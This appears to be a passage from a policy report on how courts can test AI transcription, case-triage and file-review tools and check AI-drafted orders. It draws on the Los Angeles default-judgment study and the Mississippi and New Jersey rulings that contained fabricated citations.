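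Court reporters also make more errors with some speakers than with others. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones and colleagues played recordings of African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia. On average, the reporters transcribed about 83% of the words and 60% of the sentences correctly, although certification required 95% accuracy. Replacing reporters with software whose accuracy varied less between speakers could make the record fairer, even if the software was not especially accurate overall.

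People can even write down speech that isn't there. Harrington cites the experience of Richard Rhodes, a forensic audio expert. Police had transcribed one recording as a conversation about drug weights, but Rhodes found that the speakers were discussing how much they could lift in the gym. He has also seen police transcripts of passages that contained no speech. These were poor-quality recordings made outside court, where listeners rely heavily on what they expect to hear, so they are better evidence of how expectations mislead people than of how accurate court reporters are.

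Without AI transcription, many people would realistically have no transcript at all. In England and Wales, people generally have to apply and pay for a transcript, as an MP explained in a debate on a petition to make transcripts free (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Victims have paid hundreds of pounds, and some have paid thousands. The government plans to give Crown Court victims free transcripts of the judge's sentencing remarks on request from spring 2027, but those remarks are only a small part of a trial.

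California has too few court reporters. Two legal nonprofits told the state's Supreme Court that the shortage had become a "crisis" and asked it to allow electronic recording for low-income people in civil cases when no reporter is available, according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. KFI AM 640's *California Court Case May Change Court Transcript Future* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than a million hearings a year. Transcription software needs a recording, so it can't help in cases where the law forbids one.

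Recordings can fail too. The ABA Journal describes an Ohio case in which the trial court did not start its audio system until the prosecution had begun cross-examining. The appeal court could not review the trial properly and ordered a new one. A North Carolina appeal court also ordered a new trial after faulty equipment lost crucial parts of a victim's testimony. Better transcription software would not have helped in either case, so a test should count hearings with no usable sound rather than exclude them.

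AI transcription should be compared with whatever record the person would otherwise get. Software that replaces a certified transcript has to do at least as well as the court reporter. Where people would otherwise have no transcript, a court can give them a rougher one, but it should clearly mark the text as unchecked.

### A test protocol

A county court could test transcription software in six steps, using recordings from before the tool's introduction.

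1. **Draw the recordings by chance.** The court takes ordinary hearings from every courtroom, including those with bad sound. It then adds more from groups that a random sample would contain too few of, such as people with speech impairments or strong accents, and reports those separately so that they do not distort the average. The vendor should not see the recordings beforehand or use them to adjust the software.

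2. **Make a correct transcript without the software.** Two people each transcribe the recording without seeing the software's text or each other's. A third listens to the passages where they differ, and marks as inaudible anything nobody can make out. This is expensive for bad recordings. Rhodes estimates that indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times its length to transcribe, so ten minutes could take between 10 and 17 hours. Clear speech takes far less.

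3. **Run the version the court will actually use.** The court needs the same settings, dictionary and microphones that it will have in the live courtroom. If the vendor later changes the software, the court should run the test again on the same recordings and on some new ones.

4. **Count more than wrong words.** Besides the word error rate, the court counts serious errors, wrong speaker labels and fabricated text. It includes recordings of silence, paper, coughing and two people talking at once. If the product also writes summaries, someone should compare each statement in them with the recording.

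5. **Test the human alternative on the same recordings.** The court compares the software with certified transcripts or handwritten notes, depending on what it would replace. The people scoring the errors should not know which transcript came from software.

6. **Publish the results by speaker group and courtroom.** The court gives the number of speakers, words and errors behind each rate, and enough detail for somebody else to repeat the calculation.

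A transcription tool may make serious errors even if a court finds none in testing. If errors occur independently and none appear in the *n* words tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 30,000 words, that is one serious error in every 10,000 words, or four or five in a five-hour hearing. Errors tend to cluster, for instance when a microphone fails or a witness mumbles, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testing more hearings with different speakers would reduce it more than testing more minutes of the same hearings.

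### Different standards for different uses

The pass marks below are proposals that a court could put to the people it consults. Each applies separately to every speaker group and courtroom.

| Use | What the court measures | Proposed pass mark | Rule for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a recording | Whether a search finds a passage known to be there | At least 95 of 100 passages found | Listen before relying on the words |
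| Working notes | Serious errors, including those in summaries | No more than in handwritten notes of the same hearings | Check disputed points and quotations against the audio |
| Official record | Serious errors and fabricated text left after human checking | No more serious errors than in certified human transcripts, and no fabricated text found | A named person certifies the transcript |

Word error rate is a poor measure of how well a transcript can be searched, because it counts every word equally, while people search for names, places and amounts. Software often gets names wrong. If it transcribes "Siobhán" as "Chevonne", a search for the correct spelling returns nothing, and a judge in a hurry might conclude that no one mentioned her. The court should therefore test searches using the kinds of question judges ask, and tell users that a term may have been spoken even if a search doesn't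 find it. Some errors in the surrounding words are tolerable as long as the search leads to the right part of the recording.

Working notes need a stricter test because a judge may rely on them without going back to the audio. Handwritten notes are a low standard to compare them with, since nobody can write down everything, but gaps in handwritten notes are obvious, while a full page of fluent AI text looks complete. The court should therefore also test how judges use the notes. It could plant a known error in the notes of a mock hearing and see whether the judge checks it before writing a decision.

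If an AI transcript becomes the official record, a few remaining errors could decide an appeal. The court therefore has to test the whole process, including the person who certifies the text, rather than rely on the software's low error rate or a promise of human review. It also has to keep the audio so that parties can dispute the transcript against it. Whoever settles a dispute over what a witness said should listen to the recording before reading either side's version. Harrington warns that judges are as open to priming as anyone else.

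Ireland's Courts Service makes a similar distinction for AI translation, which it is still testing. According to the Irish Examiner's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money*, its officials see a use for the software in small procedural matters, where the lack of an interpreter could force an adjournment, but plan to keep human interpreters for trials. Similarly, a transcript that has passed only the search test should not end up in a judgment. Marking every page "for search only" and linking each line to the matching moment in the recording would help prevent this.

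Transcription software may pass a test in a new courtroom where each speaker has a microphone but fail in an older one in the same courthouse. The court could then use the software in the new courtroom, keep its existing method in the older one, and test again there after fixing the sound.

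## Testing AI tools that sort cases and review files

Triage tools are harder to test than transcription tools. A court can check a transcript against the recording, but when a tool labels a case "complete" or "ready for trial", often nobody has worked out what the right label would have been. The most detailed test so far comes from Los Angeles, where a tool helped law students check requests for default judgment faster and with fewer errors. Most of the errors it prevented were wrongful rejections, which hurt the companies that sue, whereas the court's own problem had been approving requests it should have refused.

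### Four jobs and who bears the errors

Triage tools do at least four jobs, and a mistake in each falls on different people.

| Job | A typical error | Who bears it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing new filings to the right queue | An urgent request for protection joins the ordinary queue | The person who asked for help | That person, if she knows how long it should take |
| Checking files against legal requirements | A debt claim filed too late passes the check | A defendant who is usually absent | Almost nobody |
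| Identifying cases ready for trial | The court lists a trial whose main witness is away | Victims, witnesses and the defendant | Everyone, on the day |
| Scoring people for risk | A defendant who would have returned to court gets a high score | The defendant, in jail | Nobody can be sure |

Each job also has an opposite error, which may be easier or harder to see. If a tool marks a ready case as unready, the case waits longer, like thousands of others, so the error is hard to notice. This problem is worst with risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, that a court can observe the later behavior only of people it released. The records show when a released defendant misses a hearing, but not whether a jailed defendant would have attended. A court that corrects only the errors it can see will therefore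 make its tool stricter.

Routing looks like the safest of the four jobs. The National Center for State Courts lists AI-assisted case categorization in Texas among its current projects, according to Michigan News Source, which gives no design details or test results. Overall accuracy would not be enough to judge such a tool. If 100 of 10,000 filings were emergency petitions, a tool that sent all of them to the wrong queue and sorted the rest perfectly would still be 99% accurate. A court should have two clerks independently sort a sample that includes extra filings from the rare and urgent categories, then report the tool's errors for each category.

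### What the Los Angeles court had missed

Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County check up to 30,000 default judgment requests a year in debt collection cases. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond to the lawsuit, so defendants rarely point out defects in the requests. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time.

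In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from lenders and sue to collect them. Three trained law students reviewed each case separately, averaging 14 minutes per case, and the majority view on each requirement counted as the correct answer. They found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, such as a claim brought after the legal time limit or no proof that the plaintiff owned the debt. They also found that 10% of the judgments should have been smaller because the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, and that 32% of the cases had errors the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

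Part of the sample was drawn from all requests, not just those already granted. In that part, the court rejected no requests for any of these reasons, though six had the most serious kind of defect.

If 4% of 30,000 judgments a year are invalid, 1,200 people a year owe money under a judgment the court should have refused. This estimate is rough because it rests on only about eight cases out of 188, and the true share could be 2% or 8%. But it gives a court an error rate to compare a tool with, based on four-minute reviews rather than careful ones.

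### The tool and the experiment

The Stanford team designed its tool, the Default Assistant, with the court's judges and attorneys. The tool converts the filings, about 55 pages per case, into searchable text. For each requirement, it retrieves the four or ten pages most likely to matter, and a language model, GPT-4.1, picks out the relevant quotations and tables. The software then looks for each one in the original file and discards any it cannot find. The model uses the remaining quotations and tables to write a short explanation and mark the requirement "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The reviewer sees the quotations, can open the page with the passage highlighted, and makes the decision.

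To test the tool, the researchers gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training developed with one of the court's attorneys. They randomly assigned each student to work with or without the tool. Each student got 12 real cases from a pool of 168 that the developers had not used to build it. Both groups had the same files, the same checklist and up to ten minutes per case.

Students with the tool judged 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it. They also took about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49, which saved roughly a minute and a half per case. On individual requirements, the tool reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

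The published rates also make it possible to reconstruct which errors the tool prevented. The table covers 204 case reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects caught, without → with tool | Sound filings wrongly rejected, without → with tool | Change in errors | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 29 → 31 of 32 | 42 → 23 | −47% | −34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 11 → 12 of 14 | 26 → 9 | −62% | −30% |
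| Debtor's last known address | 13 → 12 of 19 | 25 → 9 | −48% | −31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 3 → 3 of 6 | 22 → 11 | −44%* | −18%* |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | No defects | 10 → 4 | −60%* | −7%* |
| Valid sworn declaration | No defects | 7 → 3 | −57%* | −30% |
| Request does not exceed the complaint | 11 → 17 of 18 | 13 → 18 | −5%* | −24% |

\* Not statistically significant.

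In total, errors fell from 167 to 91. Of the 76 that disappeared, 68 were wrongful rejections of sound filings and only 8 were missed defects. The 62% figure reflects one more defect caught and 17 fewer wrongful rejections. These are real improvements, since a wrongful rejection makes a plaintiff refile and uses up court time. But debtors have the most to lose from a bad default judgment, and they gained much less.

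The last row shows that important results can be missed by looking only at accuracy. Accuracy on that requirement barely changed, but students with the tool caught 17 of the 18 excessive requests, compared with 11 without it. They also wrongly rejected five more valid requests. A court concerned mainly with people overpaying might consider this the tool's best result, although it is based on 18 reviews.

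The gains were clearest when a reviewer had to find one fact in many pages and could then confirm it quickly. Tracing a debt through several owners also takes reasoning, and both groups missed half of the defects in that task.

Los Angeles cannot assume that its staff would improve in the same way. The students rejected too many requests, while the court had rejected almost none. Staff might therefore gain more from a tool that points out defects, or they might dismiss its warnings out of habit. They also have more experience than the students and less than half as much time. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each should have produced 792 reviews, but the two groups' figures cover only 408, and Worledge and colleagues do not explain the difference. They plan a year-long study in the court itself, which would provide much better evidence.

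The researchers also replaced defendants' names in 155 cases with names associated with different races and genders. The tool's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. That is reassuring about names, but swapping names doesn't show whether a debtor's address or spending pattern affects the result.

### What the quotations can and cannot do

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some students in the experiment accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that students without the tool had judged correctly. They still corrected most of the tool's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the tool alone, although these differences could be due to chance.

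The quotations were supposed to make this checking easy. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people rely too much on a machine's free-form explanations and do better when they can verify the evidence themselves. They also cite an experiment in which Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students AI help with legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

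All this makes it plausible that the quotations helped in Los Angeles, but the experiment did not test whether they did. No group saw the recommendations without the quotations, so the benefit could have come from the recommendations alone. A third group shown only the recommendations would have settled the question, and a court running its own test could easily add one.

Even a genuine quotation can mislead a reviewer. A complaint might state that the last payment was on December 4, 2022. That is only the plaintiff's allegation, and the law also requires sworn evidence of the date, but a hurried reviewer could mistake the allegation for that evidence. Quotations are also little help in showing that something is missing. If the tool reports that a file has no valid declaration, it has no passage to quote, so the reviewer has to search the file or trust the tool. None of the test cases had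 a missing declaration, so it is unknown how well the students would have handled one.

### When judges receive a risk score

Courts have been giving judges algorithmic advice about people for much longer. Risk assessment tools estimate whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, usually from a few facts such as age and criminal record. Most are simple statistical formulas rather than modern AI. Their predictions are moderately good. Given one defendant who later missed court or was arrested again and one who did neither, the pretrial tools that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe would rank the first as riskier about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

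Better predictions do not automatically improve decisions. In the first randomized trial of such a tool in real courts, covering 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But they released people who reoffended, and were too strict with people who would not have, about as often as judges who did not see the recommendations. The 70% can also include decisions the judges would have made anyway, so it does not measure how much the recommendations influenced them.

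Judges had mixed results when they departed from the advice. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which was a poor predictor of misconduct. In Virginia, departures from the tool's sentencing advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. Letting judges overrule a tool is therefore a safeguard only if someone checks which defendants they overrule it for.

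Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not show judges relying too heavily on these tools. In Virginia, the advice even lost influence over time. This should make courts less worried about judges obeying a risk score, but it is little reassurance about file checking. A bail judge usually has an opinion about the defendant before seeing the score. A clerk with four minutes to check a 55-page file has no opinion about it until she reads it, and a tool that marks it "Satisfied" gives her a reason to skip the reading. Heavy workloads also affect how people respond to automated advice, and they are the reason courts buy triage tools.

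### England's two Crown Court projects

The British government announced two separate AI tools in 2026, and neither has any published results. The first is a set of legal assistants, which Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court* describes as "digital paralegals" that would summarize documents, research precedents and manage case files, with no part in judicial decisions. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted in June that the technology was "yet to be developed", although the press reported the trial as if it were about to begin.

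The second, a listing tool called J-AI, is further along. New Law Journal reported that it uses technology from the National Health Service and that the government wants to extend it nationally "as soon as possible" if the pilot succeeds. The February statement to the UK Parliament that announced the pilots at Preston and Isleworth described a tool for estimating how long cases will take. The June press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, described one that identifies trial-ready cases and groups similar hearings. A court would have to test the predictions of length and readiness separately. It can compare an estimated length with how long the trial lasted, but readiness is harder to test because the court never learns whether a case it didn't list was ready.

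The courts have a good human benchmark for readiness. Under a national framework in force since 1 October 2026, described by the Judiciary of England and Wales, court staff meet prosecutors and the witness care unit three weeks before each trial week to consider certificates of readiness and anything the defense has submitted. A pilot could record the tool's prediction before that meeting, keep it from everyone there, and later check whether the prediction or the meeting's assessment was right. For a random sample of cases that the tool predicted would be unready, staff could telephone both sides and ask whether they are ready.

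The pilot's official criteria are mostly administrative. According to Parallel Parliament, the courts minister in March listed less staff effort, better timeliness and consistency, accuracy and rework, use of court capacity, and feedback from staff and judges. None directly measures what happens to defendants, victims or witnesses. Video hearings in US immigration courts would have met several of these criteria. The pilot could borrow the core principle of the judges' own listing framework, which is the human impact of delay.

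Another worry is that the decision to go ahead may come before outsiders can read an evaluation. The minister said that findings from the pilot would inform any wider use, and that HMCTS would design an evaluation to government research standards and expected to publish it "if we proceed". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued in October 2026, promises "strict safeguards and robust testing", and publishing the listing pilot's error rates would be a good way to keep that promise. The Law Society's chief executive has said that the pilot of AI assistants "must be thoroughly evaluated", according to New Law Journal.

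Even good results might be hard to attribute to the tool. In October, the Ministry of Justice announced up to £5 million for case coordinators in every Crown Court, who will find and fix problems before trial. The government has also lifted the limit on how many days the Crown Court can sit. If fewer trials collapse next year, the reason could be the tool, the coordinators or the lifted limit.

### A hypothetical: 1,000 requests for default judgment

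Suppose a court receives 1,000 default judgment requests, of which 100 are defective. Its tool catches 90% of the defective requests and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags that staff see are false. The tool is right about 900 of the 1,000 requests, or 90%, but a tool that never flagged anything would also be right about 900. Accuracy is therefore useless as a pass mark when most requests are sound.

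The share of false flags also depends on how common defects are. If only 40 of the 1,000 requests were defective, the rate the Los Angeles audit found for the most serious defects, the same tool would produce 36 correct flags and 96 false ones. Staff who found nothing wrong in nearly three out of four flagged files might stop looking carefully.

Whether staff catch the 10 missed defects depends on which files they read. If they read all 1,000, they could find them, although they may only glance at files without a flag. If they read only the 180 flagged files, all 10 defective requests pass, and 10 people face a judgment the court should have refused or changed. The court would not know, because its records would show 90 defects found and 820 requests with no problems.

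But reading only the flagged files also saves time. Reading all 1,000 files at four minutes each takes 67 hours. The court could spend that time on the 180 flagged files and a random audit of 82 others, one tenth of those without flags. Staff would then have about 15 minutes for each of the 262 files, roughly what the careful reviewers in Los Angeles needed. They should get the flagged and audited files mixed together with the flags hidden, or they will expect the audited files to be sound.

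On average, an audit of 82 files would find one of the 10 missed defects. One month's audit is weak evidence, because there is a 35% chance that it finds none. If the court handles 1,000 requests every month, a year of audits would find about 12 missed defects, which suggests that about 120 got through. The real number could plausibly be between about 60 and 210, but the court would have no estimate without the audits.

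If most of the defects the audit finds come from badly scanned files or from one company's standard form, staff can search the other unflagged requests for the same problem and reopen any judgments already granted in the affected cases.

### The choices a court has to make

If staff never open the files a tool leaves unflagged, the tool is in effect approving them, even if the court calls it advisory on the grounds that staff make every decision. The court should say this publicly. Automatic approval is hard to justify for default judgments, where the person a mistake would harm is absent. Automatically returning an incomplete request to a company's lawyers is less risky, because they will notice and can reply. A self-represented landlord or small trader may not understand the same rejection, so staff should check rejections to self-represented parties before sending them.

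The court also has to decide who sees the flag and when. Staff could record their own view of a file before seeing the tool's output, which protects their independence but gives up some of the saved time. It takes less time to hide the output on a few random files each week and compare staff decisions on those files with decisions made when the output is visible. If staff find far fewer defects in unflagged files when they can see the output, they are relying on the tool too much. A judge deciding whether to grant a judgment probably needs the evidence behind a flag more than the flag itself.

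Parties also need a way to contest the result. Most people who lose by default never took part in the case, so the court should state in the notice of judgment that it used software and explain how to ask for a full review. The court should also keep the tool's output and the quotations the tool relied on, since a debtor may need them months later, when she finds that money has been taken from her wages. In the Crown Court, the defense can already make submissions on whether a trial is ready, and could make better ones if it knew what the tool had predicted.

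The acceptable error rate depends on who bears the consequences of each kind of error, so a court should set separate limits for missed defects and false flags. Suppose the hypothetical court makes its tool more sensitive, so that it catches 97 of the 100 defects but wrongly flags 20% of the sound requests. Staff then have 277 flagged files to read instead of 180. At 15 minutes each, the extra 97 files take about 24 hours, or three and a half hours for each of the seven additional defects. Judges should decide whether preventing a wrongful judgment is worth that much staff time, rather than leave the decision to the vendor's default settings.

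A risk score cannot be equally fair to two groups by every definition when the outcome it predicts is more common in one group. Take 100 people from each of two groups, and suppose that 50 in the first and 20 in the second would miss court. A tool that catches 80% of those people and wrongly flags 20% of the others has the same error rates for both groups. In the first group, it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so a flag is right 80% of the time. In the second, it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so a flag is right only half the time. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean the same thing for everyone would be too hard on the second group. More testing cannot remove this conflict, so the court has to choose which kind of equality it wants and tell judges what a flag means for each group.

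## Checking orders and judgments drafted with AI

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued and then withdrew rulings that contained invented quotations. Someone on each judge's staff had used a chatbot. Both judges later explained that an unreviewed draft had been entered in the court's public case record by mistake, so the review that courts rely on to catch AI errors never took place. One of the courts, in Mississippi, then issued a corrected order that still contained a made-up case.

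### The Mississippi order

In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organizations sued to stop House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate granted a temporary restraining order, which blocks a law until the court can hold a fuller hearing. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the draft order.

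*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) describe the errors in their accounts of the later appeal decision. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in the roles it listed. It stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled DEI programs because of the law. It attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it, such as "critical race theory". It also cited declarations, or sworn written statements, from four people who, the appeals court said, "may not even exist".

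The state's lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July. The next day the court replaced the order with a corrected version dated 20 July and removed the original from the public docket. On 28 July Vance and Bose (2025), in *AI ruling?*, reported that the corrected order still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, which they could not find. On 1 August Wingate denied the state's request that he explain the errors and restore the original to the docket. He called the errors clerical and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted", according to the ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*. He later granted a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law until a final ruling.

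Wingate (2025) gave an explanation in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for one. He wrote to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that the clerk had used Perplexity to synthesize public information from the docket, and that an early draft had then gone onto the docket without the usual reviews. He said he had used "clerical" to mean a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning.

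The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, heard the state's appeal on 31 August 2026. One judge asked whether the panel could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. The plaintiffs' lawyer agreed that the errors were serious but said "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

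On 22 October the panel vacated the injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. It cited the fabrications and what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. One of the three judges joined only the final paragraph, which contained the result.

The injunction came after the order with the false parties. Wingate's explanation covers only the earlier order, so it is unclear whether AI had any part in the injunction. But the plaintiffs, who wrote neither order, lost their protection, and Mississippi can enforce the law again while the case continues. The plaintiffs might have lost that protection anyway because of the legal errors.

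### The checks that failed

| Check | What happened in Mississippi |
|---|---|
| Comparing the draft with the docket | The draft listed parties who were not on it |
| Review in chambers | The draft skipped it |
| Entry on the docket | Nothing stopped an unreviewed order |
| Correction | The new version still cited a nonexistent case |
| Response to warnings | A news report questioned the case in July 2025, and the court did not remove it |
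| Public record | The court removed the original, and the appeals court could read it only because the state had attached a copy to a motion |

The failed correction is the most revealing because the state, the plaintiffs and the press were all looking at the order by then, and Wingate's chambers had software for checking citations. Either nobody ran the software on the corrected version or it missed *Cousins*. The court may have fixed the errors the state had listed without rechecking the rest. Wingate's October letter does not mention *Cousins*, and the panel was still discussing the case at the hearing more than a year after the news report.

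Wingate has since required a second law clerk to review every draft and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. The printing rule is a good one because it exposes citations to cases that don't exist. But his chambers already had several levels of review, and this draft bypassed them. Adding another level won't prevent that unless staff are also blocked from docketing an order that hasn't been through it.

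### The New Jersey opinion

The opinion that Judge Julien Neals withdrew in New Jersey had subtler errors. Shareholders had sued the drug company CorMedix, which asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge's opinion of 30 June 2025 attributed two statements to the company's side that its lawyers could not find in the cited sources. As Grassley (2025) recounted in a letter to the judge, the opinion also attributed false quotations to real court decisions and said that other courts had refused to dismiss cases they had in fact dismissed. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* identifies one of the three misreported cases as *Dang v. Amarin Corp.*, a 2024 decision. A check that only confirmed that each case existed would have missed all of these errors.

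The company's lawyers wrote to the court on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained in October that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Both his chambers and the intern's law school had banned such use. Neals had announced his ban only orally, so he put it in writing. This removes one excuse for breaking the ban but doesn't help him detect violations.

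Neals issued a new opinion on 19 August. Grassley wrongly complained that it did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals pointed to a footnote in which the court said it had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". But the footnote did not mention that the draft contained invented quotations or that a chatbot had produced them.

The two judges sent their letters to the same official a day apart, and the letters share several sentences almost word for word, including "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." So they should not count as two independent accounts of how such errors happen. Robinson notes that the Fifth Circuit also relied on Wingate's own explanation.

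The attorney general's office found the errors in the Mississippi case, and a large law firm found those in the New Jersey case. Both had the time and knowledge to compare the rulings with their sources. Self-represented litigants are less likely to challenge such errors, so the known incidents are a poor guide to how often AI errors get into orders.

### What surveys show about judges' use

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, 62% had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey in their work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. They preferred products made for lawyers to general chatbots. Legal research was the most common use (30%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%).

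Random sampling doesn't correct for nonresponse, and nearly four in five of the judges asked never answered. The share of AI users in the full sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but judges who disapprove of AI or prefer not to discuss using it may well have ignored the survey. Only six appeals court judges replied, too few to draw any conclusions about appeals courts.

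The survey also asked judges how others in their chambers used AI. Legal research was again the most common use, at 40%. This figure covers only use that judges knew about, so it would not have included the New Jersey intern's. About a third of judges permitted AI in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it without banning it, and 24% had no official policy. Nearly half said their court administration had not offered any training.

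The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* describes one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states. All of them used AI, but they were early adopters, so the interviews don't show how common its use is among judges. According to Law360, those who drafted opinions with AI did so only after deciding the case themselves, and several had stopped using it for legal research because checking the results took as much time as the AI saved.

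The two groups seem to disagree about research, perhaps partly because the federal judges favored legal products over general ones. Studies cited in *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) found that general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly, while commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33%. Those studies tested models that are now outdated, and current ones are probably better. But the New Jersey errors began in research rather than drafting, so a court that regulates only drafting would not address their source.

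### New York's line between drafting and judgment

New York's court system has gone further than most in specifying what AI may do in an order. Williams, who works at a state appeals court and at the University at Buffalo, describes the rules. The courts' AI committee advises that judges may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently verify the output before relying on it. The statewide policy also treats general-purpose tools as unsuitable "for legal writing and legal research", whether the underlying model is public or private.

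The courts' technology division must approve a product before staff can use it. Approval means that the product is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task. Copilot Chat is approved, but because it is a general-purpose tool, it is unsuitable for writing orders under the policy. A clerk who sees it on the approved list could reasonably conclude that she may write an order with it. Printing the permitted tasks beside each product's name would fix this.

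The line between drafting and judgment is harder to draw. Whoever writes the first version decides which facts to mention and which argument comes first, and a judge who reads it starts from those choices. *Judge AI* (2026) tested a language model on experimental cases that human judges had decided in earlier studies. The model followed the law more strictly than the judges did, and its decisions closely resembled those of law students. *Judge AI* leaves open whether that makes it a better or a worse judge. A judge using a drafting tool may not notice the difference. For example, the draft might leave out a sympathetic fact because it has no bearing on the rule, even though she might have given it weight.

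That experiment asked the model to decide cases, and a model that has been told the outcome may behave differently. This is a good reason for judges to decide first, as the early adopters do. Before anyone opens a drafting tool, the judge could write a short, dated note of the result, the main reasons and the most important facts, which takes perhaps ten minutes in an ordinary case. The note leaves less room for the tool to influence the decision, and it is evidence of what the judge thought before seeing a draft. When the Fifth Circuit asked whether made-up citations had swayed the Mississippi ruling, nobody could point to such a note.

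### What a citation check misses

Suppose a tenant argues that she paid her rent and that the landlord served the eviction notice too late. The AI draft quotes her bank statement accurately, cites three real cases on proof of payment and concludes that she still owes a month's rent, but it never mentions the notice. Although every citation is correct, the tenant loses without an answer to the argument that might have won her the case.

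The way the draft frames the question could also do harm. If the law requires the landlord to prove that the notice was on time, but the draft is written as if the tenant must prove that it was late, she may lose because neither side has much evidence. Or the draft might state that she "did not dispute" the notice and accurately cite a page of the transcript on which she says nothing about it. That would be misleading, because nobody had asked her about the notice.

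Williams separates errors that are present in a draft, such as a false quotation, from omissions. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, but nothing in the draft shows what is missing. Williams concludes that reviewing the output cannot reveal omissions, even in principle, because finding them requires redoing the work. This is somewhat too pessimistic for court orders, because the parties have usually filed papers setting out what they want the judge to decide, and a reviewer can compare the draft with those.

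The comparison works best when both sides have good lawyers. A self-represented litigant may describe a late notice without knowing that it matters legally, so her papers contain the fact but not the argument. In a default judgment, one side has filed nothing. A reviewer then has to know which defenses the law provides and look for them, which is close to redoing the work, as Williams says. Both sides may also fail to cite a binding decision. One New York judge has complained that AI-generated filings often omit controlling decisions of the state's appeals courts.

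### Whether a judge's review is enough

Nobody reviewed the drafts of the two withdrawn opinions, so the cases show that drafts can go unreviewed even in chambers that require several reviews, but not how well judges catch AI errors. Wingate said he manages "a very busy docket", and busy courts are the most likely to want drafting tools.

People miss things when they review files in a hurry. Court staff in Los Angeles did so with default judgment requests, even without AI. Law students who tried an AI tool on the same kind of request sometimes accepted its wrong recommendations, a sign of automation bias. Neither group included judges reading drafts of their own orders. A judge has more training and more at stake, but she also has a reason to trust a fluent draft that reaches the result she wanted.

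The more errors a draft contains, the less likely a reviewer is to catch them all. The Mississippi order contained at least 23 false items: 11 plaintiffs, two defendants, four phrases, four declarations, the claim about the universities and the nonexistent case. A reviewer who caught 95% of them would on average miss about one. If a draft has ten errors and a reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching all ten is only about 35%. Most reviewers would reject a draft as bad as Mississippi's after finding the first few errors. A draft with only one or two errors is more dangerous, because the reviewer finds nothing early on to make her suspicious.

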